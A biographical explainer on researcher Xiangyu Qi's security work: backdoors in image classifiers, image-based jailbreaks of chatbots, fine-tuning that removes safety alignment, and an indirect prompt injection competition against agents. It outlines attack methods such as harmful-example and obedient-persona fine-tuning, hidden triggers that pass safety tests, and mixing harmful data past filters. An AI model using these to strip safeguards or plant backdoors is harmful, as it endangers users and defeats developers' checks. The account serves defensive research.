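# Xiangyu Qi: career and research from Zhejiang University to Princeton and OpenAI

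## Who is Xiangyu Qi, and how did he get to OpenAI?

Xiangyu Qi (漆翔宇) is a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI. He studied computer science at Zhejiang University in China and earned a PhD in electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University. He studies how attackers, and sometimes careless customers, can make machine learning systems misbehave. He began with image classifiers and turned to language models in 2023. He is best known for showing how easily a language model can lose the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A paper on that subject, which he wrote with seven co-authors, won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences.

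Qi's work involves a few technical terms. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Safety alignment is the training developers do before releasing a chatbot to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, often a customer's own. A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model, that makes the model comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

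Other terms are older than chatbots. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch of pixels. Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack produces the harmful or wrong output the attacker wants.

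### Zhejiang University and the internship with Bo Li

Qi received his B.S. in computer science from Zhejiang University in June 2021, according to his homepage. He had begun publishing before then, through a research internship with Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign at the Secure Learning Lab. Their first joint paper, in 2020, surveyed methods for proving that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer. It is the earliest entry on his page in dblp, the standard computer science bibliography. The internship's start and end dates are unknown.

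A footnote to Qi's second paper with Li records that the internship was remote. That paper, *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021), proposed a defence against adversarial examples and tested it on road signs. An attacker who doctors a speed limit sign may get a classifier to read it as a stop sign, but stop signs are octagons and the doctored sign is still a rectangle. So the researchers added weaker models that check a sign's shape and contents, and linked their outputs to the main classifier's with logical rules. A statistical model then picks the answer that best fits them all. In their experiments, the combination resisted several kinds of attack better than the usual defences, with similar or higher accuracy on ordinary pictures.

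They also proved that, under certain conditions, the combination beats the main classifier alone. The proof assumes the models make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. This is a strong assumption for attacks, since an attacker who knows about the shape detector has every reason to try to fool it too. Qi and Nezihe Merve Gürel of ETH Zurich contributed equally to the paper. It appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2021, the year Qi finished his first degree.

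Apart from his later adviser, Qi's most frequent co-author in these early years was Tinghao Xie. Their first joint paper came out in November 2021. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) looks at backdoors in models already running on somebody's device. The title page lists Qi at Princeton, Xie still at Zhejiang along with two other authors, and the remaining two at the Chinese technology company Tencent.

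Xie also has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Zhejiang, and he then joined the same Princeton department under the same adviser. The two were therefore working together before Xie came to Princeton. Zhejiang is the most likely place for them to have met, though neither says where on his homepage.

By April 2025 they had nine papers in common. Both dblp and Xie's own list of publications give that figure, and the agreement is worth having, because dblp has mixed Qi's work with that of namesakes. Its page for him includes a survey of cameras for measuring livestock and a paper on detecting objects from drones, neither of which has anything to do with him. (Nor should one confuse Tinghao Xie with Tao Xie and Chulin Xie, who each wrote one early paper with Qi.)

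### Princeton

The date Qi started his PhD is also unknown, but it was probably autumn 2021, directly after Zhejiang. He was a third-year PhD candidate when he last updated his homepage, which lists a talk at AAAI 2024, a general AI conference held each winter. The Princeton address on the backdoor paper also fits a 2021 start.

Qi names two advisers on his homepage: Prateek Mittal, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, and Peter Henderson, an assistant professor of computer science and international affairs. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers in which Qi is a mentor, also names both. Underline's *Xiangyu Qi*, a speaker biography for the AAAI talk, lists only Mittal.

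The difference is probably a matter of timing. Mittal co-authored Qi's Princeton papers from 2022 onwards. Henderson is not listed on the first version of the AAAI paper, from June 2023, but he is on the final one. The earliest paper dblp lists for both him and Qi is from October 2023 and is about fine-tuning. It looks as if Henderson became Qi's second adviser around then, when Qi was moving from image classifiers to language models, and the Underline biography kept an older wording. No source gives the date he became an adviser.

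Qi received support from Princeton's Gordon Y.S. Wu Fellowship and an OpenAI Superalignment Grant, according to *Xiangyu Qi*, a biography from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The biography also mentions coverage in *The New York Times*, which Xie says was about the 2023 fine-tuning paper.

By 2024, three of Qi's papers had earned oral presentations. Most accepted papers at these conferences are presented as posters, and only a small share get a talk. The first was the backdoor paper, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022, where Qi puts the share of orals at 4.2%. The other two were the AAAI paper, on images that jailbreak language models, and the fine-tuning paper, at ICLR in 2024. The prize-winning paper was also an oral, at ICLR in 2025.

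The Outstanding Paper Award is the most selective of his honours. According to ICLR (2025), a committee of nine started from 36 papers that had either a recommendation from the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing, or exceptional scores from the reviewers. Members picked finalists, which the whole committee then read and ranked on criteria such as theoretical insight, practical impact and experimental rigour. Three papers won and three more received honourable mentions. Qi was the first author of one of the winning papers, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and Mittal and Henderson were the last two.

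OpenAI had paid for part of that work, and the resulting paper is unflattering about how developers make chatbots safe. O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, a news article for Princeton, lists the sources of money and computing time as a Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI, a Princeton innovation grant, a research programme at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and two computing clusters, one at Princeton and one at the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

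By Qi's account, OpenAI also cited the AAAI paper in its system card for GPT-4V, which set out the risks of a model that can read images. So OpenAI had both cited his research and helped to fund it before it employed him. How OpenAI came to hire him is not public, including whether the grant led to the job.

### OpenAI

Qi had moved to OpenAI by 15 May 2025, when O'Regan's article called him a "graduate alumnus" of the department "who now works on AI safety at OpenAI". If he did begin at Princeton in autumn 2021, he finished in less than four years. The earliest possible date for the move is harder to establish, because the last page that gives his year as a student is his homepage from the 2023–24 academic year. His exact start date at OpenAI and the title and date of his dissertation are unknown. An internship at Google DeepMind during his PhD is unconfirmed.

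Little is public about what Qi does at OpenAI. MATS, which pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors, gives his title as Member of Technical Staff, which AI companies use for researchers and engineers of very different seniority. It describes his work as making language models robust, meaning hard to trick or push into bad behaviour. MATS groups its mentors into streams, and Qi is in the "OpenAI Safety Team" stream. His colleague Kaiwen Wang, whose MATS profile lists interests including safeguards and methods of alignment training, is also a mentor there. It is not known when Qi began mentoring or whom he has mentored.

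He also co-authored *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026), a large study that reports on a public competition to attack AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account, a code repository or a web browser. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read while working, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

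The author list includes "Xiangyu Qi" with the affiliation OpenAI. Other people share the name, but MATS identifies the Xiangyu Qi at OpenAI as the former student of Mittal and Henderson, and the paper's subject is close to his work at Princeton. Nine of the 31 authors, including all the lead and senior authors, worked at Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. Qi is one of the other 22, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. These 22 are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much he contributed.

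The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as a shop's or a clinic's software, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email in the inbox contains hidden instructions. If the attack works, the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user sees a normal answer and misses the deadline. In nearly all scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. A program checked the action in 39 of the 41 scenarios, and in most of them a second judge scored the agent's final answer.

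In a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all.

These percentages depend a good deal on which attempts are counted. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including the many that participants never submitted for judging. Participants submitted only 67,634, and the overall success rate among those is about 13% instead of 3%. A low rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because successes kept rising in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. At a rate of 0.5%, someone who can try a few hundred times should expect to succeed.

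On the other hand, the participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to provoke. The researchers therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message, not as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in the real world. The ranking of the models is also rough, because participants chose which model to attack, a few skilled participants produced a large part of the successes, and three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran with step-by-step reasoning on while the others ran without it.

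The arrangement involves a conflict of interest, since OpenAI's GPT-5 models were among the 13 tested and OpenAI, like other developers with models in the test, helped design the scenarios. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which removes one source of bias.

Developers can defend an agent by filtering its inputs and outputs, training the model to ignore planted instructions, or limiting what the surrounding system lets it do. Dziemian and colleagues note that determined human attackers keep getting past such defences. They gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its own models so that it could strengthen them. They also planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and newer models, because fixed tests go out of date quickly. Gray Swan held it six times between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*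 (2026), on a model from the company Reflection. It is unknown whether Qi was involved in the later rounds. The March 2026 paper is the latest dated evidence that he works at OpenAI.

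## What did he study before language models?

From 2021 to 2023, Qi worked mainly on backdoors in image classifiers, usually with Tinghao Xie. Of their four main papers on the subject, two break defences and two propose new ones. Every backdoor defence relies on an assumption about how the attacker works, and the papers examine what happens when an attacker knows that assumption and violates it.

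### Backdoors planted after deployment

Most early defences looked for backdoors in the training data, or in the finished model before its release. This makes sense if the attacker poisons the data, usually by adding a few pictures with the trigger and a wrong label so that the network learns to connect the two. But models also run on devices whose owners know little about security, and someone who breaks into such a device can change the model there.

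Qi began working on this problem while still at Zhejiang. He set out the basic idea in *Subnet Replacement* in July 2021, with Zhu and other co-authors, including some from Tencent and the University of Illinois. His CVPR paper with Xie developed it further.

The attack works because image classifiers have far more capacity than they need. Qi and colleagues showed that a very narrow part of a network, in one case less than 0.05% of its capacity, can carry a backdoor regardless of the other weights. The attacker has to know the network's architecture but not its weights.

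The researchers first tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The median attack success rate was above 99.6% for all four architectures they tried. The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, which might give the attack away, varied much more. VGG-16, a large network, lost 0.24 percentage points, while the compact MobileNet-V2 lost 9.37. On ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, and VGG-16 lost 1.28 points and MobileNet-V2 lost 13.56. The attack is therefore hard to notice in large networks but fairly visible in small ones, which are the most likely to run on a phone. This slightly weakens the paper's warning about ordinary users' devices.

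Inspecting the training data can't reveal this kind of backdoor because the data is clean. Testing the model before release can't either, because the backdoor is added later. The researchers also ran several such tests after the attack, and two well-known ones, Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, failed to stop it. STRIP, which examines each input as it arrives, could catch simple triggers, but it took extra computing time, reduced accuracy, and did worse on complex triggers.

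Ordinary computer security offers some protection. Checking that the model file hasn't changed would catch the simplest version of the attack, but not one that alters the model as it loads into memory. The attacker also needs access to the device, and anyone with that access can do plenty of other harm. A backdoor appeals to such an attacker because the owner probably won't notice it.

### The latent separability assumption

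Before an image classifier assigns a label, it converts the picture into a latent representation, a list of numbers that summarises the picture's features. In a backdoored network, the representations of training examples labelled with the attacker's target class tend to form two clusters, one of clean examples and one of poisoned ones. The latent separability assumption is that this happens reliably.

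In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) give two possible reasons for the clusters. To make the network label a cat as a "bird", the trigger has to outweigh everything in the picture that looks like a cat, so the network learns an unusually strong signal for the trigger. The network may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that has little to do with recognising animals.

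Defenders can use the clusters without knowing what the trigger looks like. They train a network on the suspect data, look for a class that splits in two, delete the suspicious cluster and train again. Two early methods of this kind, Spectral Signature and Activation Clustering, became standard points of comparison, and the papers on two later ones, SCAn and SPECTRE, reported nearly perfect detection. Defenders saw the clusters with so many different attacks that they came to expect them.

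To test the assumption, Qi and colleagues designed two attacks in which some pictures with the trigger keep their correct labels. The network then has to combine the trigger with the picture's real features, which brings the two clusters together. The researchers compared these attacks with six older ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 mislabelled pictures, about 0.3% of the training set. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for an attack that blends a faint image into the whole picture, and the second is for one that adds small patches.

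| Defence | Poisoned pictures removed, six older attacks | Poisoned pictures removed, two new attacks | Success of the new attacks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3%, 10.0% | 62.0%, 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0%, 0% | 76.0%, 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0%, 0% | 78.2%, 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9%, 0% | 69.0%, 94.8% |

With no defence, the new attacks succeeded 76.5% and 97.5% of the time, so the defences made very little difference. SPECTRE's failure is the most significant because the other three defences had already missed many of the pictures poisoned by older attacks, and Activation Clustering had removed none in two of the six cases.

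However, the new attacks became much easier to detect when the researchers used around 1,000 mislabelled pictures. Some defences that don't look for clusters also worked better. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the model with the help of a cleaned-up copy, cut the attacks' success rates to 9.5% and 19.5%, although accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to about 81%.

The results also depend on the network. These tests used a small network with about 270,000 parameters. When the same group later repeated the comparison on a standard network with 11 million, SPECTRE found 90.2% of the poisoned pictures in one attack and 77.8% in the other, enough to make both fail. But on German traffic signs, it found none. So the clusters don't always disappear under the new attacks, but a defender can't rely on them.

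Other researchers reached a similar conclusion. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) cites the work as evidence that an attacker who knows about this type of defence can get round it. It argues that every defence needs an assumption about the data or the attack, because a poisoned example can't be defined without one.

### Using what the attacker can't control

Qi's first defence, a road-sign classifier he worked on with Bo Li's group, used rules based on facts about the signs that an attacker couldn't control. When Gürel and colleagues tested it on physically altered stop signs, adding the rules raised accuracy from the ordinary classifier's 5% to 87.5%. Accuracy on unaltered signs stayed at 100%.

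The test was probably small, since every accuracy in it is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 pictures. The rules helped less against faint changes spread over the whole picture, raising accuracy under the strongest attack from 3.6% to 26.1%. In both tests, the attacker targeted the main classifier but not the added detectors.

In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) criticise the earlier approach of training a model in the usual way and hoping that the poisoned data will show. Attackers can't interfere once they have handed over the data, so the defender controls the training and can train a model that would be useless as a classifier but is good at exposing poison.

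Their method, confusion training, needs a small set of pictures that the defender knows to be free of triggers, 2,000 in the main tests. It works as follows:

1. The defender trains an ordinary model on the suspect data. If the data are poisoned, this model has the backdoor.
2. The defender gives the trusted pictures random wrong labels, and changes them at every training step so that the model can't memorise them.
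3. The model trains on the suspect data and the mislabelled pictures together, with more weight on the latter. It loses the connection between ordinary features and correct labels. The trusted pictures contain no trigger, so the connection between the trigger and the target class survives.
4. The defender discards the suspect examples that the model now fits worst, which are mostly clean, and repeats the process on the rest. The share of poison rises each time.
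5. The defender goes back to the full suspect dataset and flags each example whose label the final model still predicts correctly. To reduce false alarms, a statistical test first picks out the classes that an attacker seems to have targeted.

The researchers also prove that the best proactive detector is at least as good as the best detector of the older kind. This follows almost immediately, because a proactive defender can choose ordinary training. The proof doesn't show that confusion training is the best choice, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

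Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs, including the two they had designed to hide the clusters. It found at least 94% of the poisoned pictures in every case and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. When they retrained on the cleaned data, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. Confusion training also worked on ImageNet, where it found at least 99.5% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, and on a dataset of 600,000 software files for detecting malware.

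The method is sensitive to its set-up, though. With only 250 trusted pictures, the false alarm rate exceeded 20% in one case. The method was reliable with two architectures but often failed with two others, VGG16 and DenseNet121. The researchers attributed these failures to the two architectures being harder to train.

The method also has its own assumption, that a model can still learn the backdoor after losing the normal task. Attacks can challenge this by tying the backdoor to the normal task. In one such test, where the wrong label depended on what the picture showed, detection fell to 86.6%. That was still enough to cut attack success to 5.7%, but the researchers say that the method offers no guarantee and that stronger attacks may follow.

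### Checking inputs to a finished model

Confusion training doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model and never sees the training data. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) addresses that case, including backdoors planted after deployment. The paper came out in August 2023, after Qi had begun publishing on language models, and appeared at ICLR in 2024.

The defender again takes trusted pictures with wrong labels, and briefly and gently fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on them. This copy, which Xie and colleagues call the backdoor expert, loses its ability to recognise ordinary pictures but still responds to the trigger. The defender also fine-tunes a second copy on the same pictures with correct labels, which preserves its normal ability and weakens the backdoor.

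When a new picture arrives, the original model predicts a label. The defender then checks how much confidence each copy has in that label and computes a score:

score = confidence of the second copy ÷ confidence of the backdoor expert

A clean picture tends to score high because the second copy recognises it and the backdoor expert doesn't. A picture with the trigger tends to score low, and the system rejects anything below a chosen threshold. The defender doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like, a step at which many earlier methods failed. Neural Cleanse, for instance, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It worked well against small patches but often failed when the trigger altered the whole picture.

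Xie and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, a standard score that gives the chance that a detector rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert averaged 99.0%, compared with 83.5% for the best of the four rival detectors. It cut average attack success from 97.2% to 5.1% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 points. For the attack in Qi's CVPR paper, success fell from 99.9% to 0.4%. BaDExpert's AUROC was also above 99% for each of the two attacks that had beaten the clustering defences.

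The researchers then designed an attack against BaDExpert, using a trigger that the backdoor expert responds to only weakly. AUROC dropped to 87.0%, which would mean either more missed attacks or more false alarms. Performance also falls to about 90% when only 200 trusted pictures are available. BaDExpert filters inputs but leaves the backdoor in the model, so the protection lasts only as long as the filter stays in place.

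### Where backdoor research stands now

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because they concern image classifiers that are tiny by current standards and the methods don't carry over easily to language models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that a detector built for one kind of AI often fails on another. Their paper, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency launched in 2019. They call language models a "security crisis". There are too many possible text inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed patch of pixels.

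Defences for language models lag behind attacks, according to Reese and colleagues, and nobody can yet be sure of having removed a backdoor. In one experiment they review, backdoors survived safety training, and training on adversarial examples sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better and so hide the backdoored behaviour. In another, attackers who corrupted about 5% of the human feedback used for safety alignment could plant a trigger that switched off the model's refusals. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from, filters on a running model and continuous monitoring.

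## How did he turn to language models, and what did he find about fine-tuning?

Qi came to language models through a paper on chatbots that can read images. He and other Princeton researchers released the first version in June 2023, while he was still working on backdoors. The final version, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), showed that a doctored picture could make such a chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse.

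### Images that jailbreak chatbots

Adversarial examples were a decade-old problem for image classifiers, and nobody had found a reliable fix. Chatbots became vulnerable to them too when developers added image input. An attack on a classifier produces a wrong label, but an attacker who steers a language model with a picture may get hate speech or instructions for a crime, because the model can write anything.

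Pictures are also easier to doctor than text. An attacker can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel affects the model's answer and adjust all the pixels at once, but in text can only swap one word for another. An attacker also has far more possible images than texts to choose from. In MiniGPT-4, one of the models tested, a small image takes up as much of the input as 32 tokens of text. The researchers estimate that there are about 10^362,507 possible images of that size, and at most 10^128 texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary.

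Qi and colleagues adjusted an image until the model became likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general. They then showed the model the same image with other harmful requests. They had expected more insults, but the image also made the model comply with unrelated requests, such as one asking how to commit a murder.

They checked this by hand with 40 requests and ten answers to each. With the strongest type of image, in which the pixels could take any value, MiniGPT-4 produced disinformation 91.1% of the time, up from 48.9% with an ordinary picture. For violence and crime, the figure rose from 50.1% to 84.0%. MiniGPT-4 was evidently not very safe to begin with, so the result for LLaVA, built on Meta's more carefully aligned Llama 2, is more informative. On a standard set of prompts that invite toxic text, its share of toxic answers rose from 9.2%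 to 52.3%.

A comparable attack with text took about 12 times as much computation and worked less well, though the researchers caution that better ways of searching for text might narrow the gap.

The attacker needed full access to the model's weights, which the makers of commercial chatbots keep secret. But images made for one model also worked on the others to some extent. The best image made with MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's rate of toxic answers to 17.9%. Qi and colleagues reported only the strongest image for each pair of models, so a typical image would have a smaller effect.

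One defence, DiffPure, worked in their tests. It adds noise to an incoming image and then uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean version, which destroys the attacker's pattern. It is unknown whether DiffPure would stop an attacker who knows about it. Filters on the chatbot's answers can also help, but only if the developer runs the model, because someone who has downloaded it can leave the filters out.

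OpenAI did cite the paper, as Qi says, in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which gives an early workshop version as the reference for a new kind of jailbreak through images. But the passage describes images that contain written instructions or visual clues, while Qi's images use calculated pixel patterns that carry no message a person could read. OpenAI tested GPT-4V on screenshots of known text jailbreaks. One of its defences extracts the text from an image and runs it through a moderation filter, which would find nothing in one of Qi's images.

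The AAAI paper adds that OpenAI confirmed similar threats in private tests, which led to new protections. The system card describes tests and protections against image jailbreaks, but it doesn't credit them to Qi's work or report any test with images like those in the paper. On his homepage, Qi writes more broadly that such images may be "a fundamental adversarial challenge against AI alignment".

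The paper's method resembles prompt tuning, in which a developer leaves a model's weights unchanged and optimises the input until the model behaves much as if someone had fine-tuned it. Four months later, Qi published a paper on fine-tuning itself.

### Three ways to lose safety alignment

In 2023, companies were just starting to let customers fine-tune leading chatbots. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2, and in August OpenAI opened a fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's customers upload examples, OpenAI trains the model on them, and the customers can then use the new model but not see its weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether safety alignment survives fine-tuning.

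There is good reason to doubt it. Fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ to the model's weights θ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here aᵢ is the answer the customer wants in example i, sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and uᵢ is the user's message. Training makes the customer's answers more likely, but nothing in the formula rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests.

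To measure the damage, the researchers wrote HEx-PHI, a test set of 330 harmful requests, with 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 was given the rules and scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The researchers compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human raters, but they acknowledge that the scores don't measure how much harm an answer could do in practice.

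They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2 chatbot (7 billion parameters) on three kinds of data. For the obedient persona, the table shows the highest rate across different amounts of training.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama 2, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
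| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Each openly harmful example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. Fine-tuning on ten of them undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20. For Llama 2, training on ten examples took only five updates to the weights. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had become willing to comply in general rather than just memorising answers. The researchers concluded that safety alignment makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model, an idea Qi later developed into his work on shallow safety alignment.

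The second kind of data consisted of ten handwritten examples with no harmful content. In them, the model took on a new identity as an assistant that always obeys, and carried out innocent requests. Telling the original models to play this role usually led to refusals. After fine-tuning, the role worked as a jailbreak, although GPT-3.5 Turbo needed several passes through the data. Its harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

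The third result gave the paper its subtitle, *Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* One pass of training on Alpaca, Dolly or LLaVA-Instruct, popular datasets that developers use to make models more helpful, weakened the safeguards. The researchers suggest that the model may forget its safety alignment as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. The damage was greater when they changed the weights more aggressively than Meta recommends. It also varied by category, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones.

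This third result is much weaker than the other two, since even the worst-affected model gave the most harmful kind of answer to fewer than a third of the requests. The datasets are also broad, so the figures don't show what would happen with narrower data, such as a company's customer service records. Still, a customer with good intentions has no reason to expect a loss of safety and may not test for it. The researchers give the example of a school that fine-tunes a chatbot for teenagers and trusts the original safeguards.

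### What the researchers told OpenAI, and which remedies fell short

Qi and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publication, though the exact date is unknown. As far as they knew, none of their attacks had triggered the company's checks on fine-tuning data. They warned readers that OpenAI might add protections in response, which could prevent others from reproducing the attacks. OpenAI had supported the study with free credits for its models.

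The researchers released their code but not the harmful training examples, and they screen requests for access to HEx-PHI. Some of the fine-tuned models' answers contained what looked like real links to malicious websites.

They tried several remedies, starting with filters on customers' data. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 answers used in the first attack. Two other common tools did no better on the requests. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples, so a better filter was possible. But GPT-4 flagged none of the ten persona examples, and ordinary datasets contain nothing for a filter to catch.

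A developer can also mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. Against the attacks, adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding ten refusals to the persona examples cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%. The effect was smaller for ordinary data, where adding 1,000 refusals to Alpaca cut the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. In every case the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

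Another option is to test each model after fine-tuning and block those that fail. Qi's earlier research on backdoors was useful here, because a backdoor can defeat such a test. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret trigger. The model's harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI was 4.2%, which is almost normal, but it rose to 63.3% with the trigger. Such tests are therefore better suited to finding accidental damage than to catching an attacker.

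They also suggested making safeguards harder to remove and writing safety checks into the licences of open models. They expected that none of these measures would be enough alone, but that each would make misuse harder.

### The debate over open and closed models

Within weeks, The New York Times covered the paper in *Researchers Say Guardrails Built Around A.I. Systems Are Not So Sturdy* (October 2023). In early November, Henderson, then finishing his PhD at Stanford, wrote about the paper's implications in *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article for the university's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

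Policymakers were then debating whether to restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download. Closed models seemed safer because the developer keeps the weights. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief that the Stanford institute published on 8 January 2024, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) argued that fine-tuning services narrow this safety gap. The safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, had been about as cheap and easy to remove as those of Llama 2, an open one.

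They made four recommendations:

- Developers should warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning.
- Policymakers should encourage companies to share their safety methods, so that customers can restore safeguards afterwards.
- Governments should consider legal protection for researchers who test models responsibly, and guidelines on which results to publish.
- Policymakers should take fine-tuning into account when they compare open and closed models, and pay more attention to how people use models after release.

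The brief's central argument is sound but sometimes overstated. At one point it says that customisation gives closed models "the same risks" as open ones. But a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the data, filter the finished model's answers and close an abuser's account. It can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights. Henderson and colleagues accept that closed models may be easier to protect, with some loss of privacy for customers. They also write that most fine-tuning tends to "remove" safeguards, which fits the two attacks but overstates the effect of the ordinary datasets.

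### Safety, security and misleading tests

Qi returned to the difference between accidents and attacks in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), which he wrote with many co-authors. They use "safety" mainly for preventing harm an AI system may cause to people and its surroundings, including by accident, and "security" for protecting the system against people who deliberately attack or exploit it. The two fields developed separately and often use the same words differently, so the paper offers a common framework.

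A school that accidentally weakens its chatbot through fine-tuning has a safety problem, and adding refusal examples to the training data or testing the finished model may be enough to address it. The persona examples and the backdoor are security problems because someone designed them to pass the checks, so a defence that works for ordinary customers may fail completely against them.

Qi applied the same reasoning to open models in December 2024. Once the weights are public, the developer can't filter anyone's training data, so any protection has to be in the model itself. Henderson had worked on an early version of this idea, the "self-destructing model", which is meant to be of little use to anyone retraining it for a harmful task. Other groups later proposed safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning in language models.

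In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two of these defences, RepNoise and TAR. They found that a defence could look strong in one test and fail after small changes to the fine-tuning set-up, or even when they repeated the attack with different random choices. A real attacker can try many settings and needs only one to work, so a few failed attacks are poor evidence that a safeguard is durable. Qi and his colleagues therefore advised researchers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard resists and to claim no more than that. Their results don't rule out a durable safeguard.

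### Does fine-tuning still weaken safeguards?

Later tests on stronger models gave similar results. In December 2023, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues reported in *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* that fine-tuning on 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones could remove core safeguards from GPT-4. Two months earlier, Qi and colleagues had suggested that GPT-4 might still be safe from such changes.

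By February 2025, researchers had found the problem in models from four major developers. *Illusory Safety* (2025), a study published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and the open model DeepSeek-R1 as "illusory and easily removed". Google didn't block harmful training data. OpenAI and Anthropic screened it, but the researchers got past both companies' filters by hiding 100 harmful examples among 4,900 harmless ones. Anthropic's filter seems to have stopped their first mixture, so they had to find another.

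Filtering was still unreliable in 2026. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid harmful questions and answers inside otherwise ordinary training examples and found that typical filters often missed them. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, they propose changing the training method so that protection does not depend on spotting every bad example, and they test it with HEx-PHI.

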